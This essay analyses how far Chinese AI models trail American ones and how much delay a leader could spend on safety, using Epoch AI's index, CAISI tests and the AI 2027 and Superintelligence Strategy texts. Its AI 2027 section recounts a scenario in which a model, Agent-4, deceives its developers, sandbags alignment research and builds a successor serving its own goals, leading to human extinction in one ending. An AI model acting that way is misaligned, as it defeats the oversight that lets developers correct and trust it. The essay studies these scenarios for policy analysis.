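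Release dates can also hide Chinese progress. DeepSeek used an R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning, so it had a working reasoning model by December 2024, before it released R1. For Sonnet and V3, though, release dates understate the American lead, because Anthropic took longer to release Sonnet after training it than DeepSeek took with V3. No comparable training dates exist for o1.

### What Amodei revised

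Amodei's estimate of seven to ten months is the most useful of early 2025, because he knew when Anthropic had trained Sonnet and explained how he arrived at the figure. But he ran a company that competed with DeepSeek, and part of his case rested on internal tests that outsiders could not check. His essay gives no earlier estimate in months, so the nearest comparison is the lag of a little over a year implied by Aschenbrenner's June 2024 comparison of Yi-Large with GPT-4. The same method gives about seven months for V3 and GPT-4o. Two pairs of releases are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that Chinese developers gained ground during 2024.

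Amodei did revise his count of serious competitors. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that three to five American companies had been able to build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company could now do so too. Anthropic had for more than a year regarded DeepSeek as probably the strongest Chinese developer, so its rise did not surprise him. At the Council on Foreign Relations he called V3 "just another data point on the cost reduction curve", but said it worried him that a Chinese company had for the first time matched the engineering of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

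His count soon needed another revision. By May 2025 Alibaba had a model that beat R1 on 17 of 23 tests, by its own figures, with about a third as many parameters, and Moonshot followed in July. Several companies could therefore still build good reasoning models for at least a few months after R1's release. This matters for a pause because the leader has to stay ahead of its fastest rival. With three strong Chinese developers, a failed training run or a chip shortage at one of them would do less to protect the American lead.

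### Had the export controls failed?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1's release, argued that the controls might be speeding up the Chinese progress they were meant to slow, because engineers who could not buy enough chips were learning to use the ones they had more efficiently. It also argued that overly broad controls cost American companies sales abroad and did little to protect the American lead.

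V3 gives this argument some support, since DeepSeek worked hard to overcome the H800's slow links. Amodei replied that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. By his estimate, DeepSeek had a half to a third as many chips as the major American AI companies, so it was not much more constrained than they were. Every leading company looks for cheaper training methods anyway, because they let it train a better model for the same money. DeepSeek had also published its methods, so American companies could adopt any they had not already discovered and apply them to more chips. Greater efficiency in China would therefore not necessarily have narrowed the gap for long.

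Amodei argued that R1 could not show that the export controls had failed, because they had hardly been tested. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips. It probably bought its H800s legally before the October 2023 ban, and it could still buy H20s, which are better suited to running models than to training them. Only the H100s, reportedly about 10,000 chips, would have had to reach it through smuggling or foreign intermediaries. Amodei thought no export rule could keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. But he expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027, and $100 billion of purchases is much harder to hide than $1 billion.

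The H800s also show why export controls take time to work. DeepSeek trained V3 on them more than a year after the United States banned their sale, and a company that owns enough chips can, as Amodei put it, "make model after model". A ban starts to limit a rival when the leading models need more or better chips than the rival has already collected. A loophole that stays open for a year can therefore help the rival for several years.

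Amodei gave dates by which his claim that the export controls needed more time could be proved wrong. If the controls worked as he expected, the gap in computing power would grow with the next generation of data centers, and the gap between models should eventually follow. The releases of 2025 do not show this happening. Qwen3 and K2 stayed within several months of the American models they matched, although DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking both performed worse than the best American models in US government tests later in the year. At the end of 2025, Amodei's deadline was still at least a year away, and the dispute remained unresolved.

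### Six months out of two years, again

Amodei argued for export controls partly on safety grounds. He told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. He preferred holding China back, because speeding up leaves less time to be careful, and he wanted to use the larger lead to make American systems safe. "Let's say we're two years ahead," he said, and suggested spending perhaps six months of that lead on safety. Aschenbrenner had used the same numbers.

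The two-year lead was hypothetical, a target he hoped export controls would achieve. A week earlier he had estimated that V3 was seven to ten months behind American models. Export controls would have to extend that lead by 14 to 17 months to reach the two years in his example. Without that extension, spending six months on safety would leave the United States one to four months ahead.

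## AI 2027 and Superintelligence Strategy

Two strategy texts from 2025 did not rely on a two-year American lead. In March, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that the United States should not try to win a race to superintelligence, because China would sabotage the attempt. In April, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which an American company finds signs that its best model is working against it, while its Chinese rival is only two months behind.

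### The lead in AI 2027, date by date

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the AI 2027 scenario as a forecast, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

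The companies in the scenario are fictional. OpenBrain is the leading American developer, with the others three to nine months behind, and DeepCent is the leading Chinese one. The table shows DeepCent's lag at each date where the scenario gives one, and how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's research.

| Date | DeepCent's lag | Speed-up of OpenBrain's research |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 1.5 times |
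| August 2027 | 2 months | 25 times |
| September 2027 | 2 months | 50 times |
| November 2027, if OpenBrain keeps racing | 3 months | not given |
| December 2027, if OpenBrain slows down | none | not given |

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, from smuggled chips, older chips, and domestic chips about three years behind the best. The Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI companies around DeepCent and gather their chips at one secure site. The AI Futures Project estimated that even Google had only about 15% of the world's advanced compute, while OpenAI had 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. China could therefore catch up despite its much smaller total if it pooled its chips and the American companies did not.

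AI 2027 describes a scenario in which Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. The model triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. The agents use an insider's credentials to copy it in pieces from about 25 servers in less than two hours. The President responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but the company has disconnected its main site from outside networks and suffers little immediate damage.

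By August DeepCent is two months behind. The scenario gives no lag for the months just before and after the theft, so it is unclear how much of the four-month gain came from the stolen weights. Pooling chips also helped, as did the algorithmic secrets that Chinese spies had been collecting for years. American investigators then catch the last spy. DeepCent has to train its own models with half as much compute as OpenBrain, and it falls three months behind by November if OpenBrain keeps racing.

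### What a month is worth when AI does the research

Two months looks tiny beside Aschenbrenner's two years, but by August 2027 AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research. *AI 2027* expresses their contribution as a multiplier, which compares the progress a company makes in better algorithms with what it would have made without AI. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company does a week and a half of research in a week. The faster the research, the more of it fits into each month of lag:

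ordinary months of research = months of lag × multiplier

At ten times normal speed, which OpenBrain reaches in June 2027, a two-month lag amounts to 20 months of ordinary research.

This figure covers only better algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues credit with about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its usual rate. Averaging the tenfold rate for algorithms with the unchanged rate for computing power gives an overall speed-up of 5.5 times, so the same lag equals about 11 months of ordinary progress.

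OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August. The research separating the two companies in August therefore equals 20 to 50 months of work at the ordinary pace, compared with about nine for the six-month lag in mid-2026. DeepCent has cut its lag by two-thirds, but the research it must make up has at least doubled. Measured in calendar months, China would appear to be catching up even though its models might be falling further behind.

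A leader in this position might accept a smaller reserve, because a few weeks would preserve an advantage that used to take a year to build. But each week of delay also gives up more progress, which at OpenBrain's speed in September amounts to a year of algorithmic research.

The speed-up doesn't give human researchers any extra time. They need several days to check what Agent-3, OpenBrain's best model that summer, does in one day. In a two-month pause they can do two months of work, however much research the AIs could do in that time.

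The multiplication also stops holding when a line of research runs out of improvements. *AI 2027* calculates that if human researchers would exhaust it in five to ten years, AI researchers working 100 times faster would do so in 18 to 37 days. The leader would then slow down whether it wanted to or not, and a rival two months behind could catch up.

### How the slowdown ending spends the lead

In the AI 2027 scenario, by September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Tests suggest that it is deceiving its developers and holding back on some alignment research. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. Those in favor of continuing argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up a two-month lead.

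The scenario splits at this vote. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. China, by then three months behind, offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. The AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030.

In the *AI 2027* slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, catches Agent-4 lying about its work and shuts it down. It then trains Safer-1, which reasons in readable English so that people can notice any plotting. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain. OpenBrain's next model, Safer-2, matches the October version of Agent-4 only in January 2028, a delay of about three months.

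OpenBrain loses its lead this quickly because it gives up its best model as well as time. In August DeepCent was working at about half OpenBrain's pace, so at that rate it would have needed about four months to repeat OpenBrain's last two months of work. If OpenBrain could have kept Agent-4 and just stopped improving it, the lead might have lasted that long. A company that pauses because its newest model seems dangerous may have to go back to an older one, and the safety slack calculation does not include that loss.

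Three months is longer than OpenBrain's lead. The company can take that long because the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of its five nearest American competitors. Those competitors sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. American cyberattacks, and DeepCent's precautions against them, also slow the Chinese company by about 25%, and later by 40%. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150.

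In the scenario, OpenBrain can let its lead in months fall to zero because it has the computing power to win it back. The merger also removes the American competitors that could have overtaken it during the pause. Their leaders agree to the merger in exchange for a role in the combined project. A court challenge could easily have lasted longer than the lead.

The ending also requires alignment to go well. Within about three months of the vote, the researchers have a model that is both transparent and aligned. Some of them ask for more time when the first superintelligent model arrives in April 2028, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down is the better choice at the vote, but they do not endorse many of the other decisions in either ending. In December 2026, Lifland wrote that the American lead was "nowhere near" as long as the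 many years of slowdown he thought necessary.

### How the scenario compared with events

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the advance from automated programming to superintelligence, which takes most of 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff, the group put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group shortened its forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

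AI 2027 was less accurate about the race among American companies. The AI Futures Project estimated that the leading companies were zero to two months apart, compared with the three to nine months it had forecast. One reader replied that no company was clearly in the lead any more, because each was ahead in different areas. With such a small gap, a real company in OpenBrain's position could lose its lead within weeks of pausing, so the slowdown ending depends even more on the forced merger.

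The review did not grade DeepCent's lag because the scenario's first figure for it, six months, is for mid-2026. Six months is close to Epoch AI's seven-month average.

### The case against a bid for monopoly

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper was partly a response to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November 2024 recommendation that the United States launch a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. The paper describes such a project as a bid for a "strategic monopoly", meaning enough power to override even other countries' nuclear deterrents.

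*Superintelligence Strategy* argues, as Katzke and Futerman had in 2024, that China would see a successful American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival. China would also have reason to stop a failing one, because everyone would be in danger if the United States lost control of superintelligence. Katzke contributed to the paper's draft.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a country that lets AI systems improve themselves at full speed would probably lose control of them. Current safeguards are only partly reliable, and nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of self-improvement without risking disaster. Competition would also make leaders accept more risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Officials who fear losing an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more.

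A superintelligence project would also be hard to hide or defend. Satellites could find the site, many of the best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and no existing defense can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The site would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders, and a rival could sabotage it during the years of construction.

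### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues' alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on the Cold War nuclear standoff. If one country makes a bid for dominance, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. Since each country expects this, none tries. They believe the United States and China are already close to this position, because sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one.

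A country would start with the mildest measures, spying on the rival's project and then sabotaging it covertly, for instance by having an insider corrupt the training data. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the victim might never be sure anyone had interfered. If covert sabotage failed, the country could openly launch a cyberattack on the data center's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come next, then threats against targets unrelated to AI.

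None of this requires a lead, since a country seven months behind can cut the power to a data center as easily as one seven months ahead. A long lead may even be a liability, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect no superpower to tolerate a large disadvantage in AI. They want the United States to stay competitive but do not ask for a lead of any particular length. Their main proposal for staying competitive is to make advanced chips at home, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could turn the West's advantage in chips into a Chinese one.

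Countries would instead need to detect a bid for dominance in time and convince rivals that they would stop it. At first, they would rely mostly on spies to detect it. Later, a government could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might eventually inspect the code inside a rival's data center and report only whether the code complied with agreed limits, without revealing secrets.

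To make the threat credible, governments would prepare cyberattacks on AI projects and explain beforehand what would provoke an attack, so that a rival would be less likely to mistake sabotage for the start of a war. Governments would also build data centers far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses in 1972 for a similar reason, since deterrence depended on both countries remaining vulnerable.

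In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks and colleagues reverse Aschenbrenner's advice to keep Chinese intelligence out of American laboratories. They recommend enough security to stop well-financed terrorists, but consider protection against the most capable governments excessive. A laboratory that Chinese spies can enter is easier for China to watch and disable, which supports deterrence, but it is also easier to steal from. MAIM would therefore tend to shorten the American lead.

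The standoff is meant to be temporary. As AI makes countries richer and relations improve, they could develop superintelligence together, slowly and under joint supervision, with an agreement on how to share the benefits.

### Objections to MAIM

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, partly because it slows both countries down, but warns that it could lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated the charge that they were calling for attacks. They answered that they were describing an existing danger and proposing ways to manage it, as Cold War strategists did with nuclear weapons. They also thought missile strikes would probably be unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough.

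That answer depends on cyberattacks continuing to work. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly discuss a more expensive form of protection, moving data centers underground. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent gets considerable protection just by disconnecting its main site and limiting what each group of staff can see. The first American cyberattacks achieve little, and the later ones slow the company without stopping it. *AI 2027* is a scenario, so it cannot prove that real cyberattacks would fare as badly, but the precautions it describes are cheaper and quicker than moving data centers underground.

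*Against racing to AGI* also doubts that deterrence could halt progress permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree, claiming only that deterrence may postpone superintelligence, and they do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They do not estimate how long it would last, and anyone planning safety research around it would need that estimate.

Detection may be the hardest part, partly because advanced models share data centers with ordinary commercial services. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat fully autonomous AI research as one of the main warning signs, but companies are likely to automate their research gradually. OpenBrain's multiplier climbs from 3 to 50 in eight months, and from June the company mostly improves its existing models instead of starting giant new training runs, so China has no obvious moment to act. China also loses its last spy in August 2027, just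 before OpenBrain builds Agent-4, so it would have trouble detecting the most dangerous project in the story.

### The safety slack in each text

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has two months of slack when the committee votes, if it is willing to let DeepCent catch up. If it keeps the two-month reserve used in the earlier examples, it has none. Slowing DeepCent by 25% through sabotage extends the two months to about 2.7, and slowing it by 40% extends them to about 3.3. The rest of the time in the slowdown ending comes from the other American companies' chips.

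*Superintelligence Strategy* gives no figure, and the usual subtraction cannot supply one. If each country can reliably detect and stop the other's project, both can delay for as long as the standoff holds, even if neither is ahead. If sabotage only slows the rival, the leader still needs a lead:

safety slack = (lead − reserve) ÷ (1 − fraction of the rival's progress that sabotage prevents)

With Epoch AI's average lead of seven months and a two-month reserve, the slack is five months without sabotage. It rises to 6.7 months if sabotage prevents 25% of the rival's progress and to 8.3 months if it prevents 40%. A country with no lead beyond its reserve has no slack unless sabotage stops the rival's progress completely.

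## Epoch AI's measure of the gap

The seven-month average in the earlier examples comes from comparing models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Matching pairs of releases had put Kimi K2 anywhere from under two months to about seven months behind, depending on the American model and the test. A common scale removes most of the need to choose a model and a test, but analysts must still decide how to convert scores into months, and different methods can produce estimates several months apart.

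### One scale from 41 benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. Epoch AI finds that most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models all score near the top, and developers then move on to harder tests. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore have no benchmark in common. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks by using models that took more than one of them. Suppose model A took only an old test, model B took only a new one, and model C scored 90% on the old test and 40% on the new. C's results show how much harder the new test is, so A and B can be compared.

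The statistics come from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Each benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. For example, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As a model's capability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

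Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, from all the results. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The calculation does not use release dates, countries or compute, so it contains no assumption about who is ahead. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

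Epoch AI found that the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI launched the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models that do not reason at length. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete.

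### From a score to a lag

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last date when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag between the two dates averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The newest model in the data dates from December 17, 2025, so the analysis describes the gap up to the end of that year.

The 14-month maximum comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No Chinese model matched it until DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024. This gap is close to the lag implied by Aschenbrenner's footnote on Yi-Large. Epoch AI does not name the pair of models behind the four-month minimum, but at least two pairs fit its scores. R1 outscored o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model released 130 days earlier, and Alibaba released the reasoning version of Qwen3 in July 2025, four months after Gemini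 2.5 Pro came out.

The longest lag occurred when the score gap was small. On the September 2026 version of the scores, V2 was three points behind the best American model when it came out. The American record had risen by only about a point and a half in the 13 months after GPT-4, so a small difference in score meant a long lag.

The table uses scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The American record rises in jumps, and a Chinese score usually falls between two records. The lag is shorter if counted from the first American record above the Chinese score, and longer if counted from the last one below it. The 14-month maximum and the two candidates for the minimum match the longer count.

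| Chinese model | ECI | First US record above it | Last US record below it | Lag at release, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-mini, September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 3.4 to 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Kimi K2, July 12, 2025 | 140.6 | o1, December 2024 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 6.8 to 10.0 |
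| Qwen3 (reasoning), July 25, 2025 | 144.8 | o3, April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

R1's range is almost the same as the one to four months estimated from its individual test scores. K2's shorter figure matches the seven months suggested by its score on GPQA Diamond and is longer than the two months or less in the ledger of releases.

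The lag can also change suddenly, as the July 2025 rows show. On July 24, the best Chinese model was an updated R1, which scored within a point of the seven-month-old o1. Alibaba released its Qwen3 reasoning model the next day, and the lag fell from about seven months to under four. A government that had just begun a five-month pause, expecting to keep two months in reserve, would then have had a lead shorter than the pause. Between Chinese releases, the lag grows by a day each day, so a long lag may only mean that the next Chinese model is nearly ready.

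### Open-weight models and Chinese models

Epoch AI has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters secret. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the average score gap at seven points. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of eight points. People often quote these shorter lags as if they described China.

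The two comparisons overlap because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. But Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as a service, and in Epoch AI's December 2025 data it scored highest among Chinese models, by a few hundredths of a point. American companies also release open models. In the October 2025 analysis, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI launched o1-mini. So the open-weight lag disappeared for several weeks in 2024 because of an American model, while the best Chinese models were still behind.

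The rise from three months to four is also weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because the change in method could have lengthened the average by itself. The October study averaged the time open models took to reach each level of capability. The May study averaged the gap across days, which also counts the time spent waiting for the next open release.

### How eight points became four months

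If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, an eight-point gap should take almost seven months to close:

8 points ÷ 14 points a year × 12 = 6.9 months

Epoch AI nevertheless reports a gap of four months for the same models over the same period. Most of the difference comes from its definition of catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Suppose the best estimates are 151 for the open model and 153 for the closed one, and the open model scores higher in 40 of 500 recalculations. That is 8%, so the open model counts as having caught up even though its best estimate is two points lower.

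Epoch AI gets six months under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's best estimate to be higher. Rounding could explain the rest, since a gap of 7.5 points would round up to eight and convert to 6.4 months.

With a two-month reserve, the same scores therefore allow a delay of two months under the lenient rule, four under the strict rule, or almost five by simple division. The lenient rule identifies the newest closed model that the open one might plausibly equal. That is a reasonable worst case, but a planner who also subtracts a reserve from the lenient rule's four-month lag partly allows for the same uncertainty twice. The rule also produces shorter lags when the scores are less certain, so poor data can make a follower appear closer.

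Dividing the score gap by a yearly rate of progress has a different problem, because that rate changes. Models without lengthy reasoning gained six points a year, and at that rate an eight-point gap would equal 16 months. Epoch AI had earlier found that the record score's growth rate nearly doubled from April 2024. Converting a score gap into time requires the rate at which the leader passed through those particular scores. It is safer to look up the dates when the leader reached them.

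### What a gap of 3% or 6% means

News reports usually give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, which put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous 12 months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The same article cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7% in March and described the gap as "effectively closed". Stanford's figure for March was less than a third of Bloomberg's for May, so the two were clearly measuring different things.

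The next table converts a gap of six percentage points on a single test into months, using the two slopes above and a rate of 14 ECI points a year.

| Scores compared | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 47% and 53% | 2.6 months | 1 month |
| 93% and 99% | more than 20 months | about 8 months |

Models take far longer to gain the same number of points on a test they have nearly solved, as in the earlier example of scores of 87 and 90.

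Percentage differences are even less informative on a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as the ECI. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 157.3 and the American record was 162.5, a difference of about 3%. If Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same two models would have differed by about 8%.

The gap narrowed in the summer of 2026, but by less than the headlines suggested. In May, the best Chinese model, Qwen3.7-Max, was about eight points behind the American record. In July, K3 was about five points behind. Over the same two months, the lag at release fell by less than a month, from 5.2–6.0 months to 4.4–5.3 months.

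Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind since. Both estimates fall outside Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months.

### How far to trust the index

The uncertainty in a single model's score can change the measured gap by months. Epoch AI gives K3 a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. A score at the bottom of that interval would put K3 seven to eight months behind at its release, and a score at the top would put it about three to four months behind. These figures don't include the uncertainty in the American scores. Estimated scores also change as new results arrive, even for models whose own results have not changed.

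Two other problems probably make the gap look too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. Epoch AI thinks this may be because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The index also excludes the leading closed companies' strongest unreleased models. Epoch AI does not estimate how many months correcting for either problem would add to the measured gap. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, has reported a lag of eight months.

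*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing of ECI scores depends on the statistical model. It compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. It also argues that the acceleration of 2024 might come from how people build benchmarks. These objections weaken any calculation that divides a gap in points by 14 points a year. Looking up a lag is safer because it needs only the order of the scores and the release dates, so stretching part of the scale would leave it nearly unchanged. The lag would still be wrong if the tests reward the wrong abilities.

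### The lag in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174, *The Epoch Brief* reported on November 11. The best Chinese score in Epoch AI's September 1 data is K3's 157.3. If K3 was still the best Chinese model when Fable 5.2 came out, China was 8.2 to 9.1 months behind. That is an upper limit, because the September data lacks several models that Chinese companies released in the autumn, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

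The same scores give a much longer forward-looking lag. K3 was almost 17 points below the new record, or about 14 months of progress at the American trend. The backward-looking lag did not increase when Fable 5.2 jumped ahead, because K3 still matched the same American models from early 2026. The extra points will increase that lag only if Chinese developers take longer than usual to gain them.

Forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score 160 or more by March 2027. The first American model to do so was GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The forecast therefore implies a 27% chance that China will reach that level about ten months or more after the United States did.

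The last table converts these lags into safety slack, assuming an independent rival, no leaks and a two-month reserve.

| Estimate | Lag in months | Delay allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 2023 to 2025 | 7 | 5 months |
| Minimum, 2023 to 2025 | 4 | 2 months |
| Maximum, 2023 to 2025 | 14 | 12 months |
| Kimi K3 at release, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | 2.4 to 3.3 months |
| Upper limit, November 9, 2026 | 8.2 to 9.1 | 6.2 to 7.1 months |

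Only the maximum and the November upper limit are long enough for Aschenbrenner's six-month delay. The maximum dates from a period when the American record was barely rising and no Chinese company had yet matched GPT-4. The November gap would be long enough only if none of the Chinese models released that autumn had improved much on K3.

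## The US government's tests of Chinese models

Many of the tests behind Epoch AI's index are public, so developers can tune their models to them. The US government has tested Chinese models partly on problems that outsiders cannot see. In spring 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own published results suggested about two months. If two months of the lead are kept in reserve, the government's estimate leaves room for a six-month delay, while DeepSeek's results leave no room for one.

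### CAISI and its mandate

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), people then expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models.

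President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI also has to assess how widely people use foreign AI, the state of international competition and whether rivals' systems have security flaws. According to CAISI (2026), developers often give it versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. With full safeguards, a model that refused a hacking task would look less capable than it is.

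### DeepSeek's 2025 models and Kimi K2 Thinking

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot had released on November 6. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of five models solved, as CAISI reported in December.

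| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
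| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the September results by saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That was true of hacking, where GPT-5 led V3.1 by about 30 points. But on MMLU-Pro the two models were less than a point apart, and V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight tests.

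CAISI called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench and about seven points higher on each mathematics test, but no higher on Cybench.

CAISI did not convert these scores into a lag in months, but the models' release dates allow a rough estimate. K2 Thinking beat GPT-5, then three months old, on one of the mathematics tests, so its lag on that test was at most about three months. In hacking and software it still trailed Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May, a lag of more than five months.

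### How CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro as an open-weight model in April 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in five subjects and published the results on May 1. This time it also placed the models on a common scale.

Like Epoch AI, CAISI adapted item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference:

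p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Unlike Epoch AI, which rates whole benchmarks, CAISI rates individual tasks and uses the same slope for all of them. This comparison used results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

CAISI then expresses abilities as ratings, on a scale where 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, has a rating of 1260 and V4 Pro has 800, a difference of 460 points:

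10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

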